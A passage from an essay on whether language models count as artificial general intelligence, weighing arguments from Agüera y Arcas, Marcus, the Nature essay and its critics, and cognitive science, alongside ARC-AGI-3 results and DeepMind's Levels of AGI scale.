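2. People can describe an open-ended range of tasks in language, including tasks that no engineer had in mind.
3. Language models do many of these tasks competently without specific training on them.
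4. How general a system is and how good it is are separate matters.
5. Language models are therefore general intelligences, whatever their level.

The argument relies mainly on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of "equiantonyms", a word they use for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "open" and "shut". A user can define the term and get more examples from the model. Earlier systems could not do this. Even a network trained on many tasks could do only those its engineers had envisioned, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig still call it narrow. They compare the 2023 models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable.

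*AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from history. Robin Sloan, a novelist and programmer, lists landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and notes that each did only the job it was trained for. Language models broke that pattern, and Sloan dates AGI to the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, arguing that the model outperformed specialized systems across a wide range of language tasks. This overstates the result, since GPT-3 beat the specialized systems on some tasks and trailed them on others. Sloan also thinks that if a time traveler had shown GPT-3's developers the models of 2026, they would have called them AGI at once.

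Sloan also has a rule for people who qualify the term: "if you find yourself parsing different flavors of generality, it's AGI." By that rule, "language-based AGI" is just AGI. But a few lines earlier Sloan had parsed useful flavors of generality, by distinguishing the "immediate" generality of the big models from the "eventual" generality of a diligent person, who can work out an unfamiliar puzzle given time, and by conceding that the physical world is closed to the models. The history shows that language models are far more general than anything before them, but not that they are general enough to count as AGI, because a comparison with AlphaGo doesn't set a threshold.

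### A general interface or general ability?

A system that accepts any request doesn't necessarily fulfill it. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, had an interface as open-ended as ChatGPT's, but it mostly rephrased the user's sentences as questions. The openness of language therefore gives the argument little support by itself, and the argument depends on the claim that models *competently* do tasks they weren't trained to do.

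In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis disputed that claim. They argued that the models of the day could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without inventing facts, and that nobody would let one cross-examine a hostile witness. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had admitted that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with "pretty much any information task". The criticism was right in 2023, but most of those failures have since been fixed, and the human-level reading is much easier to defend for the systems of late 2026 than for those of 2023.

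Marcus and Davis had a second objection, which doesn't become outdated in the same way. Technologies often have uses their makers never intended. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and now people train neural networks on them. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers. Neither is intelligent, so general intelligence can't consist of being useful in many unplanned ways. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because a programmer has to work out how to solve a problem before a graphics chip can help, whereas a language model supplies the method when a user describes the problem.

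It is harder to say whether the models lacked training on the tasks. Marcus and Davis, like the critics of Microsoft's GPT-4 paper, objected that outsiders couldn't check what the model had seen in training. Testing models on invented tasks, such as the equiantonyms, reduces this problem a little, and testing them on unsolved problems reduces it more, because no answer existed for them to memorize. By early 2026 even Marcus and two co-authors acknowledged that language models had correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, though they thought the models had recombined known techniques.

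Tools also make it harder to say whether the model itself is general. *Building AGI One Word at a Time*, by Paul Smart and Robert Clowes, describes a model that cannot count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it processes text in chunks larger than single letters. It gets the right answer by writing three lines of code, which a separate program runs. Similarly, a model that cannot see can send a picture to a vision system and reason about the reply. Smart and Clowes compare such a model to a conductor. On their view, it may be a specialist in building larger systems out of outside resources, and the generality may belong to the whole system.

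A language model that solves a problem by running code has to decide that the problem calls for code, write the code, and notice if the answer is absurd. These skills are a large part of what people mean by competence. They make the model more like an accountant with a spreadsheet than a telephone operator who can reach any doctor in the country but doesn't know medicine. A claim of language-based AGI therefore needs to specify the system. The bare model, the model with a code interpreter, and the model with full access to somebody's computer have different abilities, and the label fits them to different degrees.

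The 2023 claim also covers only tasks with "quantifiable performance". That keeps it testable but leaves out much of what makes language models seem general. In the MIT interview, Agüera y Arcas's examples of the leap beyond image recognition are writing poetry and retelling a story so that its characters hold different philosophical ideas, and he stresses that such tasks have no well-defined measure. Cross-examination has no such measure either. High scores on every measurable task would still leave open how well a model does the others.

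### From "general" to "human-level"

If generality is separate from level of performance, the argument supports the modest conclusion that LaMDA and GPT-3 were general but not very good. A reader can accept this without believing that either system could do a person's job.

"AGI" usually implies a level of ability as well as generality, as it does in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the scale of that name. Someone who proves that a model is general and then calls it AGI is also making a claim about how its ability compares with that of humans, without arguing for it.

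Agüera y Arcas tends to make this addition himself. He told the Poggio Lab that he finds it "extremely confusing" when colleagues deny that the models have general intelligence, given that they "are better at a lot of stuff than you and I are". That is evidence about the models' level of ability, and it wouldn't support calling LaMDA general, because LaMDA wasn't better than its users at much. Yet he counts the early models and LaMDA's successors as general for the same reasons. Marcus and Davis reported that when they asked Shane Legg about the 2023 essay, he politely confirmed that it had lowered the bar for AGI.

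The two conclusions need different evidence. Doing new kinds of task passably is enough to show that a model is general, but showing human-level ability on text tasks requires comparing the model with people over a wide sample and reporting its failures as well as its successes.

### The *Nature* essay and its critics

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, argued in a *Nature* comment that current LLMs already have human-level intelligence. According to Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, they require breadth, meaning ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those fields. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They also don't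 require a system to work as a brain does or to surpass people.

Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Another group at the same university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They judge that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't think general intelligence requires the third, because hardly anyone would qualify.

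The argument depends mainly on the expert tier. A model can pass for human in a chat by being agreeable and vague, so that test measures manner as much as ability. Olympiad problems are hard, and manner doesn't help solve them. But they come from a few fields that suit exams, and the essay's starting definition is much wider. According to that definition, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers quote it, a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It doesn't specify which human, a gap that Aguilera Briones found in similar wording, and no individual can do almost everything that some human can.

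The essay dismisses the objection that a general intelligence needs a body. It argues that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that paralysis did not diminish the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then calls it "an anthropocentric bias" to count the human abilities that involve movement. The alien might be intelligent and still fail the essay's definition. Story's objection is fair, but the essay could have avoided it by claiming only human-level intelligence on tasks that need no body, a claim that the examples of Hawking and the alien would support.

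In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object mainly to the evidence. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills and developers train for them, so high scores may not carry over to other settings. They cite medical tests in which models kept answering correctly after researchers removed information the answers should have depended on, then went wrong when the questions changed slightly. In another study, models and people often agreed on the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people withheld judgment while models still gave confident ratings.

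These findings are the best part of the reply, because they show failures at text tasks and so count against the human-level reading itself. They concern particular models from 2025 or before, and someone would need to repeat the tests on current ones. The accompanying argument about mechanism is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, though nobody supposed that the birds could reason flexibly. But researchers would find the limits of a pigeon's understanding by setting it other tasks, so the example is a reason to test behavior in more varied ways, not to disregard it. The reply also discounts the models' mathematics because some of the problems they had solved were obscure. That was reasonable in early 2026, but AI has since solved well-known problems.

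Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another published reply, argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. For LLMs we do have one, the statistical prediction of text, so we need not appeal to understanding. Vannacci would accept AGI only if a system's behavior went beyond what its known mechanism could explain. It is hard to see how any machine could pass this test, since engineers build machines out of known mechanisms. By the same rule, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience fully explained their behavior. Also, knowing how developers trained a model doesn't tell us how it solves a given problem. Bergen, one of the essay's authors, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of where the models' abilities came from.

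The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the point more clearly in the comments at Daily Nous. In principle, a look-up table could hold a sensible reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. So the right outputs can't by themselves prove intelligence, and what we know about how a system produces them is relevant evidence. This seems correct about the word "intelligence", but it matters less to a hospital or a law firm, which could use the table if it worked. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call criticisms of this kind "prescriptive", because they require a system to be built in a certain way as well as pass the test. They reply that if the test isn't good enough, one should improve it, but Maudlin would answer that no test of outputs could be good enough.

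### Slow learning and missing invention

Joscha Bach complained to Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need the whole internet. Chen and colleagues had already offered a partial answer. They compare two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. The slow learner is no worse at chess. This argument works less well for general intelligence, which includes coping with new tasks. If both masters take up a new game tomorrow, the one who learned chess in a year is more likely to do well.

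A language model learns slowly in training, from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, but it can then learn a new task quickly from a few lines of prompt. What it learns from a prompt is fragile. Agüera y Arcas admits in the MIT interview that a long context window (the text a model can take into account at once) has not proved a substitute for long-term memory. Models with room for all of *The Lord of the Rings* still do worse after a long series of changed instructions, because they retain the old ones and lose track of the order in which the changes came. This is a gap in what the models can do with language, and it matters for a system meant to do a person's desk job over months.

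Bach, however, asks for more than human efficiency. Bach's ideal system would be more compact than we are, would have read far less, and would learn and reason "much better than us". People don't meet that standard either, so a system could fall short of it and still match them.

Ben Goertzel objects that Astra lacks a creative spark. Unlike LeCun's point about robots, this objection is relevant to the human-level reading, because people often invent things on paper, and a system that couldn't would be unable to do a text task. But Goertzel's evidence is his personal experience with one model, and he compares that model with a veteran researcher rather than a typical office worker.

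### Would mastering language be enough?

Landgrebe, who works at an AI company in Cologne, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, defend the sufficiency reading. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) quotes their book as calling mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI". Landgrebe and Smith use the claim that it is necessary to argue that AGI will never exist.

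Landgrebe and Smith (2019) already make the full argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no computer program can implement one. Since AGI requires the ability to hold a human dialogue, they conclude that AGI is impossible. They defend the dialogue requirement with examples of work such a system might do. A robot that moves waste has to understand a shouted warning, and a program that processes insurance claims has to understand the claims exactly. A system that talks to customers has to discuss any topic they raise, without making them adjust to talking to a machine.

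They give three reasons why the mathematics must fail. First, human conversation lacks the Markov property, meaning that what comes next depends on much more than the current state. They say known methods cannot model such processes. Second, conversation varies so endlessly that no collection of examples could be large enough to train on. Third, much of what a speaker means is never spoken, so even a perfect record of the words would leave it out.

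All this was easier to believe in 2019, when they could write that five decades of work had produced nothing close to human dialogue. The first edition of their book appeared in the same week as ChatGPT. Dependence on the distant past has not stopped language models, which choose each word based on everything in a context window that can hold hundreds of pages. Nor has the variety of human conversation, at least not to the extent predicted. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, had a more basic criticism. He argues that they show only that *existing* mathematics can't model the brain, then conclude that no mathematics ever will. He also thinks they demand perfection. People constantly misunderstand each other and are still generally intelligent, so a machine might also manage with an imperfect model.

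According to the publisher's description, the core argument is the same in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). Landgrebe and Smith can maintain it because they define "mastery" of language broadly. In their 2019 paper, they treat language as a bodily skill related to grasping an object. On their account, a speaker pursues intentions in the world, watches the listener's face, and revises those intentions while talking. A being that could do all that would very likely be generally intelligent, but only because their definition of language already includes perception, purpose and social understanding.

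Agüera y Arcas needs a less demanding notion of mastery, one that a model can reach by training on text, and it is an open question whether the rest of his argument follows from it. For example, a system might write flawless instructions for carrying a sofa down a spiral staircase but, when carrying one, fail to detect that the sofa was about to get stuck.

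## Does skill with language carry over to sight, action and the physical world?

"Language-based" marks a real boundary only if abilities divide by modality. If a system's skill with words tells you almost nothing about how well it will handle a photograph or a physical object, the qualifier is a useful warning. But if one underlying ability serves for all of them, the qualifier describes little more than which inputs and outputs engineers have connected, and adding a camera and a robot arm would make it obsolete. In people, language is surprisingly separate from other kinds of thinking. The evidence about machines is more mixed.

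### Language and thought in people

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, studies which parts of the brain people use for language. When volunteers in a scanner read or listen to sentences, a network of areas, usually on the left side, becomes active. The same network responds little or not at all when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. A scan could miss a small contribution, so evidence from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, also matters. Some people who can hardly produce or understand a sentence can still do mathematics, play chess and work out what someone else believes. In 2024 Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded that language is mainly a tool for communicating thoughts and that people can think without it.

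These patients had language for decades before they lost it, so their cases don't show that anyone could learn arithmetic without it. A machine also need not be organized like the human brain, and Agüera y Arcas denies that language models have any such division.

Tenenbaum, a colleague of Fedorenko's at MIT, applies the distinction to machines in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He separates knowing the rules for producing and interpreting sentences from being able to use language together with logic, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a good deal of the first ability. Researchers could use it to predict how the brain's language areas respond to a sentence and how long readers pause at a surprising twist. But it had very little of the second ability, which shows that a machine, at least a weak one, can have the first without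 much of the second. GPT-2's successors are far better at both.

Tenenbaum also argues that intelligence starts before language. Babies and mice work out how objects behave and what to do about them, and a mouse does so with no text to learn from and a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's. Language models start with language instead, which he thinks explains their odd failures. OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe. People can play tic-tac-toe entirely in writing, though, so this failure shows uneven skill within language rather than difficulty going beyond it.

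In January 2025 Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed pictures of stacked blocks to models that accept images. The models could name the blocks' colors, but they struggled to match people's judgments of whether a stack would stay up. An older program, which rebuilds the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments, matched those judgments closely.

Tenenbaum and his colleagues then tried the problem without pictures. They gave a language model descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table, had it translate each description into a simulation program, and ran the program to see whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. The results matched people's judgments almost as closely as in the version with images. Tenenbaum takes this as a reason to give language models a supporting role, translating words for a system that does the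 physical reasoning. But the experiment shows that a description can carry enough information for a physical prediction. The models' weakness in the picture study was at least partly in working out the arrangement of the blocks from the image. The study would have to be repeated to find out how much of that weakness remains in current models.

In the 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, AI researcher Benjamin Spiegel argues that joining models of text, images and movement won't produce general intelligence. Spiegel thinks a system should first learn by acting in an environment, and that sight and language should grow out of that. Spiegel also thinks a complete definition of AGI must include physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot. On this view, "language-based AGI" is a contradiction, and extending the label to images wouldn't fix it. This is mainly a theory about how to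 build a capable system, though, and later results could undermine it. If a system built from separate modalities repaired cars reliably, how it had learned would matter little to most of its users.

### Do abilities rise together?

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a statistical pattern they call a general factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found the same pattern in 2024 when they compared 591 language models on twelve tests. The tests were all in text, so they can't show whether the factor extends to images or movement, even though the result seems to count against dividing abilities up. The factor may also partly reflect how much a developer spent, because a bigger model trained on more data gets better at most things at once.

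ARC Prize's *Results* allows a smaller comparison between two kinds of puzzle. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few solved examples and has to work out the rule. In ARC-AGI-3, it has to work out what to do in an unfamiliar game. The table gives both scores for 19 models or model families released between July and November 2026. The eight that scored below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 all scored about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-3. The other eleven scored between 2.6% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

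Scores on the two tests rise together, but a high score on the first did not guarantee a high score on the second. GPT-5.6 got 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 83.9% and 72.4%. Some of that difference may come from the test setup, since the table doesn't separate results by setup. Still, GPT-5.6's skill at static puzzles was a poor guide to its skill at games, even though both tests use colored grids. Written exams have much less in common with work in a kitchen than these two tests have with each other.

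### Screens and robots

The leading models can handle more than text. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only images. It also beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended.

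These results show that one system can be good with both words and images, but its skill with images may not come from its skill with words, because developers train such models on pictures too. It would be evidence of carry-over if learning from text and pictures made a system better at something else, such as moving objects.

Google DeepMind found some carryover to physical action in 2023 with RT-2, a model that controls a robot arm. Its developers took a model already trained on text and images from the web and trained it further to write out the arm's movements as strings of numbers, much as it would write a sentence. In situations not covered by the robot's training, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training. Asked to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 could choose a toy dinosaur. The web training improved its choice of objects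 but didn't teach it any new movements.

Robotics companies describe a similar split today. Junghee Ryu, who runs the robotics startup RLWRLD, told Thorbecke (2026), in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, that language models understand their circumstances and plan actions very well but still can't do any job that requires dexterity. Ryu's company develops models for five-fingered robot hands, so he has a reason to stress this limitation. His claim is still plausible. People have written down how to fold a shirt many thousands of times, but they hardly ever mention how hard to pinch the collar, because they do that by feel.

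Robots also do much worse outside the laboratory. Thorbecke cites Stanford's latest AI Index, which found a vast gap between their performance in controlled labs and in simulated households. In a long-running survey, hundreds of AI researchers predicted in 2016 that machines would fold laundry better than people by about 2022. In 2024 they said 2030, which was again six years away. For assembling any Lego set, the date moved from 2025 to 2031. These forecasts don't measure what robots can do, but the researchers moved their AGI forecasts earlier over the same period, which suggests they did not expect physical skills to keep pace with language.

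### ARC-AGI-3, a test without words

ARC-AGI-3 looks like an ideal test of whether a language model's abilities extend beyond language. The ARC Prize Foundation describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as a set of turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid, with each cell in one of 16 colors. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on things a small child understands, such as that objects persist, bounce and fall, and that some pursue goals. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. Models are told only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to reply.

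The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each completed level it is

score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs ten times as many moves as the baseline gets (1/10)², or 1%. One that needs twice as many gets 25%. The formula caps the credit for being quicker than people, and later levels count for more than early ones.

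The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official results.

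In March 2026, the highest-scoring leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapted one (see table).

| Model | Date of result, 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | none reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | none reported |
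| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(The 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra is the foundation's own figure, slightly below the 66% that Forlini reported at the launch.)

The two harnesses differ in what the model remembers between moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted harness preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories instead of dropping the oldest part. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness even at the lowest reasoning setting, "none". So the gap of thirty-odd points between the two results reflects a difference in memory, not modality. Human players keep their train of thought between key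 presses, so the adapted result is the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness.

### Did the models see the games?

The models apparently never saw a picture, which matters more for the question of modality. Human players look at a colored board, but the interface sends models each board as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's documentation. In July OpenAI confirmed that a move returns only "a text representation of each frame" and the current level. Models also answer in text. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* accepts either a reply that names a move or a short structured one with coordinates. The post about Astra doesn't restate the input format,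 but it describes the harnesses in terms of memory and mentions no images, so Astra most likely played from numbers as well.

Some teams that built their own harnesses used images. One prize-winning entry could choose between a rendered picture, a text grid and a tool for zooming in, and its developers credited part of their gains to this mixture, according to ARC Prize. But a model can also do without images. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved every level with its harness without screenshots.

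A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore no evidence that a model can see, but it is good evidence that a system working only through text isn't confined to verbal subjects. A player has to discover what the objects are, how they move and what the goal is, without being told any of this in words. Astra made up a compact notation to keep track. One of its notes, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two colored mechanisms. If "language-based" means text in and text out, the term covers any problem that someone can encode as text.

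ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can make sense of a physical scene, because each game reaches the model already encoded as 4,096 numbers and doesn't change until the model moves. To present a kitchen this way, a person or another system would have to turn it into numbers that show where the kettle ends and the counter begins, and update them whenever something moved. The designers left this difficulty out on purpose, because they wanted to test reasoning and not perception or reflexes. They cite a case in which Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game after researchers gave it a specially built harness, and conclude that reading the grid wasn't what held models back. But on another game it scored zero with and without the harness, so the argument is convincing only for the first game.

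Tenenbaum wants AI to build small models of a situation and use them to reason, and he acknowledges that scientists have so far written at least part of those models by hand. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote its own models for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the combat rules and another to predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Zeng, Wang and colleagues made this method explicit in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by having language models write each game's rules as a program, test it and use it to plan. This is close to what Tenenbaum asked for, except that a language model directs the process. His claim that such a system needs a different foundation looks weaker than when he made it, though these games are far simpler than a room full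 of people.

### What a full score leaves open

ARC Prize said from the start that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this after testing Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told the Australian Computer Society's publication that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of AGI. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in the name.

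The foundation gave its warning before the result, which counts against the suspicion that it is moving the goalposts because it needs a next test to run. It has also been candid about a wrong prediction. It had expected AI to go on needing many more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games. Instead, with the adapted harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. Astra was more expensive than people, though. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

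The foundation suspects that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in the first two ARC-AGI tests. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched color names to the numbers those puzzles use, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colors. If something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, a perfect score would be weaker evidence of skill at unfamiliar tasks than it appears. The private games differ from the public ones to make such preparation harder, and 100% on games that developers couldn't inspect is still impressive. Testing the same models on other kinds of unfamiliar problem would settle the matter.

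A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, a group for researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It reports strong results in several areas and none in others. Even for Turing's imitation game, one of the oldest tests and one that needs only a keyboard, it has evidence only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra itself. The same is true of the Lovelace Test, which checks whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain by how they built it.

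The proposed tests also include making coffee in an unfamiliar home, attending university as a robot student, and holding down ordinary jobs. Software must be connected to a robot to take the coffee test, and if the robot drops the pot, the gripper may be at fault.

AGI Society cautions against crediting any one AI system with what several can do between them. Its example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, where a stronger internal model found the proof and Astra formalized and verified it. The same caution applies to modalities. Waymo's cars drive themselves and Astra fills in tax forms, so "AI can drive and do taxes" is true of the field, but neither system does both, though many people do.

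### Does the body count?

Scientific American describes the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The test is attractive because almost any adult would pass and no amount of exam practice would help. But it combines at least three abilities: knowing how people make coffee, recognizing this particular kitchen's filters and scoop, and handling them without breaking anything. Language models have had the first for years, and an observer couldn't tell from a failure which of the other two was missing.

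*A Definition of AGI* (2025), which Marcus helped to write, takes the opposite approach. It combines results from the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people into a score from 0% to 100%, so a system might qualify as AGI without being able to handle physical objects.

The coffee test is a bad definition of general intelligence because Stephen Hawking, the example Chen and colleagues use, would have failed it. A definition that excludes him can't be the right one for machines either.

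Each example of disability shows only that a mind can do without the particular abilities that person lacks. A paralyzed person usually still sees the kitchen, remembers handling cups or watching others do it, and notices when the water is about to boil over. Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind, still had her sense of touch. Thorbecke points out that when Keller's teacher spelled "water" into her palm, Keller felt a "wonderful cool something" running over her hand. Her life is often cited in these debates as proof that language alone is enough for a mind, but it shows only that a person can do without sight and hearing, not that a mind can do without every sense at once, as a text-only model would have to.

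A better coffee test would have the system watch through a camera and direct a helper who does exactly what it says. It would have to find the filters, notice if the helper picked up the salt, and adapt if the coffee maker turned out to take capsules. A system that knew coffee only from recipes might fail. The test would measure perception and practical understanding without also measuring the quality of a robot's motors, so a person who couldn't move could pass it.

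A definition based on paid work, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, is different because much of that work is done by hand. Counting dexterity under such a definition insults nobody, because the question is how much of the economy machines could take over, not who is intelligent. Ryu's objection to recent claims of AGI and LeCun's reply to Wilson about robots and cars are both strong under this definition but weak under a purely cognitive one.

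What "language-based" tells readers therefore depends on the definition of AGI it qualifies. Under an economic definition, it excludes a large share of jobs. A cognitive definition never required manual ability, but the label should still warn people about possible weaknesses in sight and physical understanding. That warning is partly out of date for current models, which can read a screen and finish a video game from its images. Neither a score on a text-grid test nor a robot's clumsiness can establish how far the warning still applies in a kitchen.

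To be consistent, we should also treat language the same way as hands. Fedorenko's patients, who have lost language, would fail every written exam in this debate, yet some can still play chess well. Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language necessary for AGI, but if people can keep so much of their intelligence after losing language, it is hard to see why a machine that never had any would be disqualified. Tenenbaum notes that people tend to confuse fluency with intelligence, which hurts speakers who stutter or have an accent. The same confusion makes fluent machines seem more intelligent than they are.

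## How do levels and scores measure partial general intelligence?

Calling a system partly general requires a way to measure how general it is. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale puts each system on one of six levels, while *A Definition of AGI* gives it a percentage. Both reduce a long list of strengths and weaknesses to a single rating, so somebody has to decide how much the weaknesses count.

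### The "Levels of AGI" scale

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality separately, so each system gets a level for performance and a column for generality. The table shows the June 2024 revision of the scale, with some of the paper's examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
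| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
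| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

From Competent upward, the percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill. To be Competent at writing English, a system has to do at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. The Emerging level instead compares the system with an unskilled human. A system that is much better than a beginner but worse than the median skilled adult fits neither description, and since the scale has no level in between, it stays at Level 1 (Emerging). "Emerging AGI" therefore covers ChatGPT as it was in 2023, but it would also cover a system at the 45th percentile of skilled adults in every desk profession, a level at which people hold those jobs now.

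Morris and colleagues don't always apply their own criteria. Their Expert level requires a system to match the 90th percentile of people trained in the skill, but they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people have no training in drawing, and DALL-E 2 would probably have scored lower against working illustrators.

To count as general, a system must do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. The scale leaves out physical tasks because most definitions of AGI do, and because robots lag behind software. On this view a robot body makes a system more general, but a system can be AGI without one. Morris and colleagues allow that a machine might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks, but even then the test for AGI would not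 require one.

Morris and colleagues define a general system's level as the minimum it reaches on *most* tasks. By that rule, they rated the chatbots of September 2023 "emerging AGI", judging them Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect the right figure to be very high but below 100%, since no person is good at everything either. They also didn't propose a list of tasks, so their placement of ChatGPT was an informed judgment, and they call their placements approximate. These gaps hardly mattered in 2023, because the chatbots were so far from Competent that almost any list would have given the same answer. They matter a great deal for the models of late 2026. A supporter could list many tasks on which these models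 beat the median skilled adult, a skeptic could list many on which they don't, and the scale has no procedure for deciding between the lists.

A single level also hides differences that matter for safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, and such a system might still be rated "emerging" overall. They recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels along with the overall rating. This is good advice, and it is nearly an admission that the overall rating isn't enough.

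A system's level also doesn't show how much it does on its own. Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for that, running from tool and consultant up to fully autonomous agent, and they expected agents to need Virtuoso-level AGI or better. Companies built agents before models reached that level. Evaluators now routinely test models that work alone on software tasks, though few people would call those models virtuosos at most cognitive work. Morris and colleagues partly foresaw this, noting that an uneven system might work more independently in the areas where it is strong.

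### Is "emerging AGI" a kind of AGI?

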